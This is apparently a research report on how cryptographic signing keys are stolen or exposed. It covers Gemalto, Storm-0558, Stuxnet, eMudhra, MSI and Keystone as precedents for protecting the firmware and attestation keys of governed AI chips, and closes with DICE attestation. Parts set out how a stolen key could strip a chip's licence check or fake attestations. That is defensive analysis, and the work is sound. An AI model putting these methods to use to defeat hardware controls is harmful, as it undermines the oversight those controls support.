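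Someone with a phone's Ki can record its radio traffic and decrypt it, including traffic recorded before they had the key. This leaves no trace on the operator's network, which largely explains why the theft stayed secret for about five years and why nobody in the phone industry exposed it. Gemalto learned of the operation from reporters. Its security team started investigating that week and at first found no sign of a break-in.

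Six days after the story appeared, Gemalto (2015) reported that an operation by the two agencies "probably happened" and identified two intrusions from 2010 that might have been part of it. In June 2010 its staff had noticed someone spying on the office network at a French site. In July they found someone sending a customer fake Gemalto emails with malicious attachments. Gemalto dealt with both intrusions at the time but did not work out who was responsible.

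The company denied that the agencies could have taken keys from it on a massive scale. Its best arguments come from the leaked documents. It had never sold SIM cards to four of the twelve operators listed, including the Somali one, and only 38 of the 1,719 key exchanges in one GCHQ table came from SIM suppliers. These figures suggest that the agencies got most of the keys in that sample from someone other than the SIM makers, though the theft was no smaller for the people whose phones used those keys.

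Gemalto's other assurances are weaker. It detected intrusions only in its office networks, where it stored no keys, and inferred that the intruders had gone no further. But it spent only six days reviewing events from five years earlier, and it had not recognised the operation at the time. GCHQ claimed the opposite in an internal slide ("believe we have their entire network"), though it may have been exaggerating too.

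Gemalto also said that stolen keys would be useless against 3G and 4G phones. But Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, had told The Intercept that an eavesdropper would need the keys for these newer networks because they had fewer other weaknesses. Those networks also derive their encryption from a long-term secret in the SIM, so Gemalto's statement looks too strong, though operators that use their own custom algorithms would be harder to attack. Windows Central's *Gemalto denies 'massive theft' of SIM card encryption keys* relayed a follow-up in which several security researchers accused the company of playing down the affair. It is still unknown how many of Gemalto's own keys the agencies took.

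### Storm-0558

When someone logs in to a cloud email service, the service gives their browser a token, a signed file that stands in for the password from then on. Anyone who holds the key that signs tokens can create one for any user without a password. In 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which several investigators tie to the Chinese government, was doing this with a key Microsoft had created in 2016.

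The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a panel of American officials and private experts, interviewed 20 organisations and had Microsoft's cooperation. It found that the key should have worked only for consumer accounts such as Hotmail, but Microsoft's software also accepted signatures from consumer keys for business and government mailboxes, a flaw Microsoft had not noticed. Together, the key and the flaw let the group open essentially any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service.

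The key should also have been out of use by then, because Microsoft had meant to retire it in March 2021. But the company changed its consumer keys by hand, and it stopped changing them that year after the process was linked to a major outage. It had no automatic alert to warn staff that an old key was still active.

The US State Department detected the group. It paid for a premium service that included a log of every access to a mailbox, and its analysts had written their own alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to flag unusual access. On 15 June 2023 they noticed anomalies, and the next day the alert went off several times. The alert had raised false alarms before, and this activity could also have been innocent. The analysts rated the event as moderate but investigated it and contacted Microsoft the same day.

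Microsoft then needed ten days to understand what it was looking at. It assumed that the group had stolen passwords or broken into people's devices, which is how such intrusions usually work. On its advice, British investigators spent two days collecting as many of the victims' devices as they could, and learned nothing from them. On 26 June Microsoft discovered that the intruders' tokens carried the signature of the 2016 key, although its own identity system had not issued them. (The Board dates the invalidation of the key to 24 June, two days before this discovery, and doesn't explain the order.)

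After Microsoft invalidated the key, the group tried to regain access by phishing, which persuaded Microsoft that the fix had worked. The group also kept trying to sign tokens with the old key. Because Microsoft no longer used that key, every new signature had to come from the group, which helped investigators work out how far the intrusion had spread.

The group broke into accounts at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, and the group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department. It had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. Microsoft dated the start to 15 May, but the Board heard that it might have been earlier, because logs normally went back only 30 days.

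Storm-0558 could read almost anyone's email, but it had few victims. Microsoft believes the group limited itself deliberately, weighing what it could learn against the chance of detection. Some of the State Department accounts belonged to staff preparing the secretary of state's trip to Beijing that June. This selective use roughly matches how the holder of a revocable key would behave under Axelrod and Iliev's model, although one case is a weak test of it.

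Microsoft never established how or when the group got the key. It drew up 46 hypotheses, ranging from an insider stealing the key at its creation to a quantum computer breaking the cryptography. In September 2023 it announced that the group had probably got the key from a crash dump, a snapshot of memory that a computer saves when a program fails. It soon realised that it had no evidence of any dump containing the key and told the Board so in November, but did not correct the public statement until March 2024.

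Storm-0558 had also been inside Microsoft's corporate network between April and August 2021, using the account of an engineer whose company Microsoft had bought. Microsoft suspects that this intrusion is connected to the key theft but has found no direct evidence. If the group took the key then, the theft stayed secret for about two years, but the known facts allow for anything from about a month to seven years. The Board could not rule out that the group had taken other keys.

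The group may have stolen keys before. Google's analysts linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to the 2011 break-in at the security company RSA. The thieves took the secret keys behind SecurID, a login token that tens of millions of people used.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a worm built to sabotage industrial equipment, mostly in Iran. It altered the code on Siemens controllers so that machinery ran outside its proper limits, while replaying earlier, normal readings to the operators. Journalists and researchers widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially acknowledged it.

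The worm installed two Windows drivers, programs that run with deep access to the system. One started the worm whenever the computer booted, and the other hid its files on USB sticks. Both carried valid signatures from Realtek, a large Taiwanese maker of computer components. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* shows that the worm could work without these signatures, since the earliest version, from June 2009, had an unsigned driver, and the worm got into computers through flaws in Windows. The key helped the worm avoid detection, because security software tends to trust files signed by a well-known company. *Myrtus and Guava, Episode 2*, a post on the antivirus company Kaspersky's Securelist blog, suggests that the signature might have hidden the worm from antivirus products for months.

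The drivers' signatures date from 25 January 2010. The worm was discovered that June because computers kept crashing. *The Man Who Found Stuxnet* (Kaspersky, 2011) is an interview with Sergey Ulasen, who then worked at VirusBlokAda, a small antivirus company in Belarus. A customer in Iran had reported random crashes and reboots. Ulasen attributed them to a Windows misconfiguration or a conflict between programs until he learned that freshly installed machines on the same network were crashing too. He then got remote access to an infected machine and found the worm.

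Ulasen and his colleagues started with the worm's code, not its signature, and concluded that someone had stolen the certificate only after they found that the worm used previously unknown flaws in Windows. They wrote to Microsoft and Realtek but got no proper answer from either. Ulasen later thought this unsurprising, because theirs was a small Belarusian company with no contacts at either firm. They then published their findings.

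VeriSign, which had issued Realtek's certificate, revoked it on 16 July. The next day the antivirus company ESET found a similar driver with the signature of a second Taiwanese firm, JMicron. Bureau (2010) reported in *Win32/Stuxnet signed binaries* that this driver was compiled on 14 July, after the first discovery had become public. Bureau could not tell whether the attackers were replacing an exposed key or had always used different keys for different attacks. Realtek's certificate had expired in June, whereas JMicron's was valid until July 2012, according to Sean's *Another Signed Stuxnet Binary*. VeriSign revoked JMicron's certificate on 22 July.

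One key was used far more widely than the other. Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers by late September 2010, some 60% of them in Iran, and nearly all the samples it collected were 2010 versions with signed drivers. Kaspersky's monitoring network had detected the JMicron driver only twice, once in Russia and once in Ukraine, when Securelist's *Myrtus and Guava, Episode 4* appeared. Kaspersky's analysts never found the version of the worm that should have carried that driver.

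Nobody has publicly explained how the attackers got the keys, and the theories rest on circumstantial evidence. Both firms had offices in the same science park in Hsinchu, so Symantec speculated that someone had walked in and stolen them, and Abrams (2010), in *Why steal digital certificates*, suspected an inside job. Securelist's *Stuxnet and stolen certificates* suggested that both companies had been infected with Zeus, a criminal program that steals certificates, and that the attackers might then have bought the keys. Abrams doubted this because Zeus's operators were probably after the certificates of banking websites. A year later Duqu, a spying program that Ulasen said was based on Stuxnet's source code, turned up with a driver signed in the name of a third Taiwanese firm, C-Media.

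### The three cases compared

| | Gemalto | Storm-0558 | Stuxnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the key allowed | Decrypting a phone's traffic, including old recordings | Forging access to almost any Exchange Online mailbox | Passing off malicious drivers as a known company's software |
| How long the secret held | About five years | Between about a month and seven years | About five months after the first known use of Realtek's key; a few days for JMicron's |
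| Who discovered it, and by what sign | Reporters, from leaked documents | The State Department, from unusual access to mailboxes | An antivirus analyst, from crashing computers |
| How widely the thief used it | Unknown; GCHQ collected at least several hundred thousand keys | 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts | About 100,000 computers; two detections for JMicron's key |
| What the victim never learned | How many of its own keys the agencies took | How or when the group took the key | How the attackers got the keys |

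### What gave the thefts away

None of the key owners in these cases noticed the copying, because copying a key leaves the original in place. Gemalto detected intruders but did not connect them with its keys. By the time of the Board's review, Microsoft knew that the group had once been in its network looking for information about identity systems, but it lacked the logs to determine whether the key was taken that way. The absence of any sign of theft from an AI chip manufacturer's signing system is therefore only weak evidence that its key has not been stolen.

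Two of the three thefts were discovered because someone used the stolen key, and both discoveries involved a good deal of luck. Storm-0558 had to send its forged tokens to Microsoft's servers. America's cybersecurity agency, CISA, later imitated the attack and concluded that the group could not have avoided creating the log entries that exposed it. But few, if any, of the other victims had bought that log, and the Board heard that few organisations studied it closely. If the State Department had chosen a cheaper licence, the group might have continued for much longer.

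Stuxnet was discovered because it crashed computers, which had nothing to do with its signatures. If the worm had been more stable, Ulasen's customer would have had no reason to call. The discovery also came late, and Symantec thought that the attackers had probably completed their first attack by then.

The keys' owners were also badly placed to detect the misuse. Stuxnet's drivers ran on computers that Realtek had no access to, and GCHQ could decrypt phone calls on its own machines. Only Microsoft ran the servers where the thief used its key, and a customer still noticed the misuse first. A chip manufacturer, like Realtek, would usually have no access to the machines running forged firmware. It might hear of the firmware from a stranger, as Realtek did, and its response would depend on whether the message reached someone who understood it.

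Using a stolen AI chip key to attack other people's chips resembles the Microsoft and Stuxnet cases, because the altered firmware would run on machines whose owners might notice something odd. Using it to deceive a verifier is closest to Storm-0558's forgeries, because the false reports must reach a computer the verifier controls, which can at least record them. Using it to remove the restrictions on one's own chips is more like decrypting recorded phone calls, because neither requires sending anything to anyone.

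### Thefts that nobody found

These three thefts are known only because they were discovered, and there is no reason to think that undiscovered thefts resemble them. This selection bias can be strong. Suppose, as an illustration, that spies steal equal numbers of two kinds of key. Thefts of one kind are noisy, with a 50% chance of coming to light each year, and thefts of the other are quiet, with a 5% chance. After five years, the public would know of 97% of the noisy thefts and 23% of the quiet ones. Noisy thefts would outnumber quiet ones in the public record by about four to one, while nearly all the thefts still hidden would be quiet.

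The same bias affects how long thefts seem to stay secret. The Stuxnet theft took five months to discover, but that figure can't serve as an estimate for thefts in general because it leaves out those nobody has discovered. The true average could be many times longer.

The Gemalto case is the most informative because Snowden's documents, which came from the thieves' own files, revealed the theft without anyone having to detect it. The documents suggest that such thefts were routine. GCHQ had automated the collection of keys, and by May 2011 it was targeting more than a dozen Gemalto sites and preparing a similar operation against a German competitor, Giesecke & Devrient. The Intercept also cited earlier reporting that Australia's signals agency had stolen about 1.8 million keys from an Indonesian operator. Schneier (2015), in *NSA/GCHQ Hacks SIM Card Database and Steals Billions of Keys*,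 called the odds that the NSA and GCHQ had attacked only Gemalto "extraordinarily low".

That is an expert's judgement, and nobody seems to have measured how many thefts stay hidden for each one that becomes public. The files are also a narrow sample, since they concern one group of allied agencies and their statistics cover only three months. A plan to steal from a competitor also doesn't prove that the theft took place.

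Failed thefts are also mostly missing from the record, which biases it in the other direction. GCHQ's lack of success in Pakistan is public only because of the same leak. Companies that successfully protected their keys have no incident to report, and may not know that anyone tried. If the usual attributions are right, the three cases show that several states thought such keys worth having, but not how often a state that goes after a well-guarded key succeeds.

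### How an AI chip key differs

A chip manufacturer's root key is in some ways easier to protect than the keys stolen in these cases. SIM makers had to send a copy of every Ki to an operator, and GCHQ stole the keys in transit. Microsoft's key belonged to an online service that constantly signs tokens. A firmware root key signs only a few releases a year and never has to leave its owner, so the manufacturer can keep it in a hardware security module with no network connection. The Realtek and JMicron keys did the most similar job, signing low-level software for other people's machines, but less is known about how the thieves got in than in the other cases.

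A per-chip identity key, such as the one the factory burns into each H100, is closer to a Ki. As in the Gemalto case, a factory that keeps copies of these keys, or sends them to anyone else, gives a thief the chance to steal them in bulk.

Other differences favour the thief. The keys in the three cases were meant to have limited lives. Gemalto pointed out that most of the SIM cards in the countries concerned were prepaid and lasted three to six months. Microsoft had planned to retire its key after about five years, and Realtek's certificate expired within months of being used to sign Stuxnet's drivers. A stolen firmware root key that can't be revoked would stay useful for a chip's whole life, which would justify far more effort than GCHQ spent on reading six people's email.

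Who owns the machines probably matters most. When the use of a stolen key exposed the thief, the people running the affected computers wanted the intruder out. The State Department paid for logs and investigated an alert that could have been a false alarm, and the Iranian customer kept asking for help until someone found the worm. A company that has disabled the licence check on its own chips has no such interest, because its staff installed the altered firmware on purpose. They would be unlikely to report it to the manufacturer.

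Of the three cases, only Gemalto is a precedent for that use of a key. The theft stayed secret until someone with access to the thieves' files leaked them to reporters.

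## Evidence from keys whose exposure became public

Once a key's exposure is public, nobody has to detect it, and the main concern is how quickly the systems that accept the key can stop accepting it. In October 2026, eight keys belonging to the Indian company eMudhra turned out to be so weak that anyone could work them out, and browser makers blocked them within hours. In 2023, the Taiwanese computer maker MSI lost control of keys whose public halves are fixed in the hardware of machines it had already sold. Keystone, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency, announced in October 2026 that a thief had taken a key it cannot replace in any existing device.

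### eMudhra's eight guessable keys

When a browser connects to a website, the site presents a certificate to show that a certain public key belongs to it. Companies called certificate authorities, of which eMudhra was one, sign these certificates. Browser makers keep a list of the authorities' root certificates. An authority uses its root key to certify a few intermediate keys, which it then uses to sign websites' certificates. Anyone with an intermediate key can make a certificate for any website and impersonate that site to people whose traffic they can intercept.

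eMudhra generated 24 intermediates on 30 April 2025, and eight of them had almost no randomness in their private keys. Six of the eight were for websites and two were for software publishers. Markovic (2026), in *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone*, relays the company's explanation: a faulty script had created a second, weaker set of keys, with labels resembling those of the good ones. The company then published certificates for the weak set. Two independent audits missed the error, according to Greig (2026), in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*.

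A private key of this type is a number, d. The matching public key is d × G, where G is a fixed point on a curve that everyone uses and "×" means adding d copies of G together using the curve's addition rule. Computing the public key from d is easy, but recovering d from the public key is impractical if d could be any of roughly 10<sup>115</sup> numbers. eMudhra's eight values of d all lay between 4 and 237. In *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, Helme (2026) describes computing 1 × G, 2 × G, 3 × G and so on until the result matched the public key in the certificate. A laptop recovered all eight keys in less than a second. The certificates looked normal because even 4 × G is a valid point on the curve, which may be why the auditors noticed nothing.

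Nobody had to steal these keys, because they had been available to anyone for over 17 months, though the exposure wasn't known. A spy who tried the arithmetic in mid-2025 could have used the keys as secretly as stolen ones.

A researcher known only as Wayne found the problem on Saturday 17 October while checking a public database of authorities' certificates. The Hacker News' *Eight eMudhra CA Keys Compromised, Triggering Emergency Fixes Across Browsers and Software* (2026) gives the times of the Chrome and Firefox blocks. Dennis Jackson, a cryptography engineer at Mozilla, listed the later blocks on a public page, *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (Jackson, 2026).

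| Time after the first report | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Chrome team receives Wayne's report, at 18:05 UTC |
| 1 hour 40 minutes | Chrome blocks the six website keys |
| 2 hours 1 minute | Mozilla receives the report |
| 4 hours 54 minutes | Mozilla finishes sending its block to Firefox |
| The next day | eMudhra revokes the certificates |
| 2 days | Apple blocks them; makers of other software receive a private warning |
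| 3 days | Microsoft blocks them; Mozilla makes the incident public |
| 5 days | eMudhra announces that it is leaving the business |

Chrome and Firefox could move this fast because both regularly fetch a list of certificates to reject, so users did not have to install an update or restart. Chrome also blocked the public keys instead of the individual certificates. Another authority, Sectigo, had signed a second certificate for each of the eight keys, so blocking only eMudhra's certificates would have left the keys trusted through Sectigo's root.

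### How Wayne proved it

To support the claim, Wayne included in the report a short message, "We have a problem here - Wayne", signed with each of the eight private keys. Jackson published the signatures with instructions for checking them. A reader first confirms that the public key in the file is the one in eMudhra's certificate, then confirms that the signature on the message is valid under that key. Each step takes one command in OpenSSL, a free and widely used cryptography program.

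eMudhra had no reason to sign a stranger's complaint about its own keys, so someone else must have been able to use them. A valid signature on an ordinary certificate would not have shown this, because eMudhra might have made it. Signing a message to show control of a key is called proof of possession, and it normally leaves the key itself secret.

The eMudhra keys became public within hours of the announcement. On 20 October, The Hacker News reported that nobody knew how the keys had left eMudhra. By that evening, Helme had posted all eight, and others had recovered them independently. *eMudhra kills its certificate business after researchers cracked its private keys* (Otto, 2026) reports that an AI agent repeated Helme's work from a single prompt.

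### What is known about misuse of the eMudhra keys

Chrome, Firefox and Safari accept a website's certificate only if its issuer has entered it in public logs, under a system called Certificate Transparency. Before Chrome's block, the logs contained no website certificate issued under any of the six keys. The Chrome team concluded that no forged certificate could have been trusted by default in Chrome or in other browsers that require logging.

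That is good evidence about browsers for the whole period since April 2025. It is much weaker evidence about other software, because a forger attacking a program that ignores the logs would not have entered the certificate in them. The logs also can't show whether anyone misused the two keys for software publishers.

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, looked directly for misuse. Over a week starting on 21 October, its proxy software recorded about 22,000 attempted connections involving certificates made with the weak keys. Cloudflare's *4 real?* (2026) reports the results, and the Russian security journalist Antipov describes them in detail in *HTTPS подделали за считаные минуты. Тысячи устройств продолжают верить фальшивым сертификатам* (2026).

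About two thirds of the attempts went to test sites that researchers had set up so people could check their own software. Nearly all the rest went to servers whose owners had apparently made the certificates themselves. In the remaining 160 or so connections, or 0.7%, the certificate carried somebody else's domain name. Some of those names belonged to services for internet-connected devices. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had intercepted its traffic. The certificates in these connections seemed to have been installed directly on servers, and the names did not match the sites, so a normal check would have failed anyway.

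Cloudflare did not take this as proof that no one had intercepted traffic, since an attack on a few chosen people would be much harder to detect. The count also began four days after Wayne's report, so it doesn't cover the 17 months before, and it included only connections that passed through Cloudflare's own systems.

One of the forged certificates was dated 20 October, less than an hour after the incident became public. A forger chooses the date in a certificate, so this is weak evidence that somebody started forging with the keys almost at once.

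### Software that went on trusting the keys

eMudhra's own revocation on 18 October had no effect on a great deal of software. Helme lists common tools such as curl, git and package managers, along with programs written in Python, Go or Java. By default, most of these trust a file of root certificates on the local disk and check neither revocation lists nor the public logs. They stop trusting a bad key only when someone installs a new version.

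The fix could leave some programs on a machine unprotected. Apple had blocked the keys on its computers by 19 October. But the copy of curl that comes with macOS reads a separate file of trusted roots, and Jackson noted that Apple had not updated that file.

Cloudflare measured the remainder by running about 50 million tests through the pages it uses to tell people from bots. Up-to-date browsers mostly rejected the weak keys, but some 30–40% of the small browsers built into Android apps still accepted them. Automated programs on large networks accepted them in more than half of the tests. Cloudflare warned that bots were heavily over-represented in its sample, so these shares don't apply to internet users in general. The trend is perhaps more informative. Repairs progressed quickly at first, then slowed markedly.

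Cloudflare's own repair took longer than Chrome's. It began on 19 October, and an AI analysis of Cloudflare's source code took four hours to find the remaining components at risk. By 30 October the company had fixed all its priority systems, with a few minor tasks left. Few organisations could search their software so thoroughly. Brian Fox of the security company Sonatype told Greig that most have no list of where they store trusted certificates. He expected old releases, forgotten containers and embedded devices to remain exposed for a long time. The original certificates do not expire until April 2040.

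### eMudhra's exit

On 22 October, eMudhra (2026) announced that its board had decided to leave the website certificate business. In the announcement, its chairman said the unit brought in only 1% of revenue and blamed compliance costs, free competitors and "social media amplification". The share price had fallen 40% in two days. The company estimated that customers had to replace about 30,000 certificates.

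The announcement left open what else might be wrong. In November eMudhra revoked eight more intermediates. Krčmář's *eMudhra zneplatnila dalších osm mezilehlých certifikátů* reports that the investigation could not document that the company had handled their private keys safely when it created them. Microsoft then withdrew its trust as well, according to iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens*. The Chrome Root Program had already removed one of eMudhra's two roots, and it now restricted the other. Its notice, *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store*, said that eMudhra had not convincingly shown that the danger was limited to the known weak keys.

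### MSI and Intel Boot Guard

In April 2023 MSI, which makes motherboards and laptops, confirmed a break-in that a ransomware group called Money Message had claimed. The group reportedly demanded $4 million, and in May it published files it had stolen. Binarly, a firmware security company, found private keys in the files. The keys for signing firmware images covered 57 MSI products, and the keys for Intel Boot Guard covered 116.

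Boot Guard is Intel's secure boot for PCs, and it is closer to an AI chip's secure boot than any other system in these cases. At the factory, the computer maker burns a hash of its public key into fuses. When the computer starts, a small program signed by Intel uses that key to check a file called the key manifest. The manifest authorises a second key, which the maker uses to sign a policy containing the hash of the first block of firmware. If the block does not match that hash, a strictly configured computer will not start.

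Intel pointed out that the computer maker generates these keys and that none of Intel's own signing keys had leaked. This limited the damage to machines whose fuses held the matching hash, though Binarly warned that these might include some models from other manufacturers.

The two kinds of key differed in what MSI could do about them. Firmware normally contains the public half of the key used to sign its updates, so MSI could include a new one in its next release. Customers would still have to install the release, and Binarly's founder, Alex Matrosov, said MSI had no automatic update system like those of Dell or HP.

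MSI could not change the fuses. Boot Guard allows a limited repair because the key manifest has a version number. If only the lower key has leaked, the maker can sign a new manifest for a replacement key and raise the minimum version that its computers accept. But Binarly listed keys for both levels among the leaked files. Anyone with the upper key can sign a manifest with any version number, just as a holder of an AI chip's firmware root key can get past its anti-rollback counter. For products whose upper key leaked, the only complete repair is to replace the hardware.

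No attack using the leaked Boot Guard keys seems to have been publicly documented. One reason may be that an attacker must also write altered firmware into the computer's memory chip, which takes administrator control or physical access, and people with that much access often have easier options. But malicious firmware is hard to detect and few owners look for it, so the lack of reports is only modestly reassuring.

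An owner who dislikes MSI's firmware could also use the leaked keys to sign a replacement and run it on their own laptop. This would harm nobody, so nobody would report it as an attack, and MSI would have no way to notice it. On a governed AI chip, the same act would remove the licence check.

### Keystone's write-once key

A hardware wallet is a small device that stores the secret keys to its owner's cryptocurrency. Buyers worry about counterfeits, because a fake wallet could hand those secrets to a thief. Keystone therefore gives each device an authentication key. The Hacker News' *Keystone to Destroy 18,835 Hardware Wallets After Hackers Steal Device Verification Key* (2026) describes how the check works:

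1. The owner opens Keystone's verification page, which displays a QR code containing an encrypted number.
2. The device scans the code, decrypts the number with its stored key and displays it.
3. The owner types the number into the page, which confirms that it is correct.

The right answer shows only that the device has the key, not that Keystone made the device. This distinction began to matter when someone else obtained the key.

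An intruder got in through a flaw in a monitoring tool on Keystone's website. The company found the intrusion on 20 October and blocked it that day. On 24 October it disclosed that the intruder had taken customers' shipping details, and on 26 October that the intruder had also taken the key. The 25,964 stolen buyer records make the key's theft worse, because a counterfeiter would know who had bought a Keystone and where they lived. The company has reported no counterfeits or thefts of cryptocurrency.

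Keystone could not give its existing devices a new key because the factory writes the key into memory that accepts data only once, and the firmware rejects a second key. These restrictions also protect the key from tampering. The company could have changed its verification page to reject the old key, but then every genuine device already sold would have failed the check along with the fakes.

Keystone chose to rely on arrival dates, and considers a device genuine if it arrived before 20 October and passes the check. If a device with the old key arrived later, passing is no longer enough, and the owner should wait until the company's support staff have confirmed it. The 18,835 unsold devices carrying the old key were genuine, but a buyer could no longer tell them from good counterfeits, so Keystone decided to destroy them and put a new key in future devices.

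The cut-off, 20 October, is the day Keystone found the intruder, but the company has not said when the intruder first got in. If the key was stolen weeks earlier, a counterfeit could have arrived before the cut-off and would now count as genuine. Setting the cut-off at the earliest possible date of theft would be safer, but it would cast doubt on more of the devices owned by Keystone's real customers.

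### What determined the speed of repair

| | eMudhra | MSI's Boot Guard keys | Keystone |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the loss came to light | A researcher tested public certificates | The thieves published the keys | The company found an intruder |
| Delay before the public knew | Over 17 months from the keys' creation | About a month from MSI's confirmation of the break-in | Six days from the intruder's discovery |
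| First effective block | 1 hour 40 minutes after the report | None | None for devices already made |
| What had to change | Browsers and other software | The computers | The devices |
| Can outsiders confirm the loss? | Yes, by calculation | Yes, by comparing the leaked keys with MSI's firmware | No, they rely on the company's word |
| Known misuse | About 160 suspicious connections, no interception found | None documented | None reported |

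In these cases, learning of the exposure early did not lead to an early repair. Keystone announced the loss within a week but could not fix any device it had made. eMudhra's keys were exposed for over 17 months before anyone reported it, yet Chrome was protecting its users less than two hours later. The difference is that Google controls the list of keys Chrome trusts and can change it remotely. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but the mechanism is clear enough that more cases would probably show the same thing.

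Even on the web, quick repair depended on who controlled the software that trusted the key. A few browser makers could protect many millions of people with one decision. For other software, thousands of developers and administrators each had to act, and many had not by the end of the month.

Both Keystone and Chrome also used dates to preserve existing trust without extending it to anything new. Chrome's limit on eMudhra's remaining root exempts certificates with a log timestamp up to the end of 16 November 2026 and rejects later ones by default. The public logs supply that timestamp, so neither eMudhra nor a thief with its key can backdate it. Keystone's delivery dates likewise come from outside the device. Such a rule works only if the checker has a date that the forger did not write. An AI chip checking firmware at power-on would generally have no such date, so it could not accept the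 manufacturer's old signatures while rejecting a thief's new ones.

### Why a leak is easier to prove than a secret theft

One signed message was enough to prove that eMudhra's keys had been compromised, and anyone could check it without trusting Wayne, Mozilla or the company. Anyone who downloads a private key from the MSI leak can likewise confirm that it is real by calculating the corresponding public key and checking that it matches the one in MSI's firmware.

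With a secret theft, the only outsider sure to be able to produce such proof is the thief, who has every reason not to. The owner may suspect a break-in but can't search the thief's computers. Another government might learn of the theft from its own spies, but without a copy of the key it could offer only documents or testimony, which the owner can dispute, as Gemalto did. Even a forged file proves little to the public. Its signature is valid, and only someone with a complete record of everything the owner has signed can tell that this file isn't in it. (Public logs are a way of giving outsiders that record.)

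Outsiders know that Keystone's key was stolen only because the company admitted it. They have no copy of the key and no counterfeit to examine. The admission is credible because Keystone lost nearly 19,000 devices by making it. A chip manufacturer in the same position would stand to lose much more, and nobody outside could contradict it if it stayed silent.

The owner also has trouble proving that nobody has copied a key. A signature shows that someone has the key, but not that nobody else does. The nearest substitute for proof is good records from the moment of the key's creation, preferably with independent witnesses. eMudhra had roughly this problem in November. Nobody had demonstrated that its remaining keys were compromised, but they lost trust because the company's records were not good enough to show that it had handled them properly.

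A proof of possession doesn't show how many people can use a key or since when. Wayne's signatures showed only that at least one outsider could use the keys, and in eMudhra's case it turned out that anyone could. With an ordinary stolen key, a signed message from a stranger might mean that a single thief wants money, or that the key is already circulating among dozens of buyers.

### When the owner wants to keep the bad key

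Browser users and browser makers both want to reject a compromised key, since accepting one exposes the user to fraud. Nearly all the software that still trusted eMudhra's keys in late October did so through neglect, and its owners gained nothing from the delay. The owner of a governed AI chip, however, may have a strong incentive to delay revoking a leaked firmware root key, because revocation would remove a way to bypass the licence check.

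According to the Chrome Root Program, a user or company can override Chrome's new limit on eMudhra's remaining root by explicitly trusting that root. This is reasonable on the web, where the people who make the exception mostly bear the risk. A chip governance scheme could not allow such overrides, because it is meant to restrict the owner's choices.

Cloudflare's data give a small hint of how owners behave when a powerful key becomes public. Apart from the test sites, most of the connections it recorded went to servers whose owners had apparently used the weak keys to make certificates for themselves. Their motives are unknown, and many were probably experimenting. They did this within days, even though they had little to gain beyond a certificate that other authorities issue for free.

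The browser comparison fits better for the party that checks a chip's attestation. A regulator's verifier, like Chrome, runs on computers whose operator wants to reject forgeries. If the identity root key leaked, the regulator could stop accepting it within hours. The regulator would then face Keystone's difficulty, because genuine chips would also fail the check until the manufacturer issued them new certificates.

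## What firmware and attestation anomalies can reveal

A verifier can reject a compromised key within hours, but only once somebody knows about the compromise. After a silent theft, the regulator has to infer it from anomalies, such as an unrecognised firmware hash or attestations for the same chip from two places.

Secure boot does not detect firmware signed with a stolen key, because the signature is valid. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) says the boot checks ensure that a GPU "will always run only authenticated and uncorrupted firmware". This holds only while nobody else has the signing key. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the results that its verifier software produces, including whether secure boot is on. That result would still be "true" for a chip running a thief's firmware. Detection therefore depends on the chip measuring its firmware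 and reporting the result accurately, even when the firmware is hostile.

### How DICE ties a chip's attestation key to its firmware

The usual way to achieve this is a standard called DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), from an industry body. Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) describes how a device creates an identity value from a secret unique to that device and a measurement of the first code it runs. Android Open Source Project's *Device Identifier Composition Engine* explains how each later stage repeats the process. In outline:

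1. At power-on, the program in read-only memory hashes the first firmware stage.
2. It puts the device secret, this hash and the chip's configuration through a one-way function. The output is a new secret, called a compound device identifier (CDI).
3. It derives a key pair from the CDI and signs a certificate for it, which includes the hash of the first stage.
4. It starts the first stage and hands over the CDI and the key pair, but not the device secret.
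5. The first stage does the same for the second stage, using its own CDI in place of the device secret.

Leaving out the configuration, the derivation is:

CDI₁ = F(device secret, hash of stage 1)

CDI₂ = F(CDI₁, hash of stage 2)

Suppose a thief changes stage 1 and signs it with the stolen firmware root key. The chip starts it, but the new hash gives a different CDI₁ and so a different attestation key. The altered firmware can sign reports with this key, but the key's certificate contains the new hash. The firmware would need the approved version's key to pass verification as that version, and it can't calculate that key without the device secret.

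This protection depends on the hardware hiding the device secret in time. One example is Caliptra, an open-source security block that companies can build into their chips. Under its specification, from the CHIPS Alliance, the hardware clears the secret as soon as it has derived the identity key, and only the read-only program can use that key.

Nvidia's H100 appears to work in a similar way. Gu and colleagues report that the chip derives its attestation key from measurements made at start-up, and that Nvidia's verifier checks that the firmware ID in the certificate matches the one in the report. Nvidia also says that the certificates of its external root-of-trust controllers comply with DICE.

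In DICE, an altered stage can misreport whatever starts after it. If a thief alters stage 2, the genuine stage 1 correctly reports stage 2's changed hash, but stage 2 can then report anything about stage 3. This is why Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2026), a draft for public review, makes trust in each layer depend on all the layers before it. A verifier that finds a bad hash should disregard everything after it in the chain.

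The other limit is that the same firmware on the same chip always produces the same key. If an approved version has a flaw that exposes its attestation key, the chip's owner can keep claiming to run that version after installing something else. The verifier can fix this by no longer accepting the flawed version, because a corrected version has a new hash and therefore a new key.

### What a verifier sees when each key is lost

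If a thief has only the firmware root key, DICE still works as intended. The thief can run altered firmware but can't make the chip report it as approved. The verifier sees a genuine chip with valid certificates and a firmware hash that matches no reference value.

If only the identity root key is stolen, real chips still reject altered firmware, but the thief can fake attestations from chips that don't exist. These attestations can report any approved firmware hash, and their signatures are valid.

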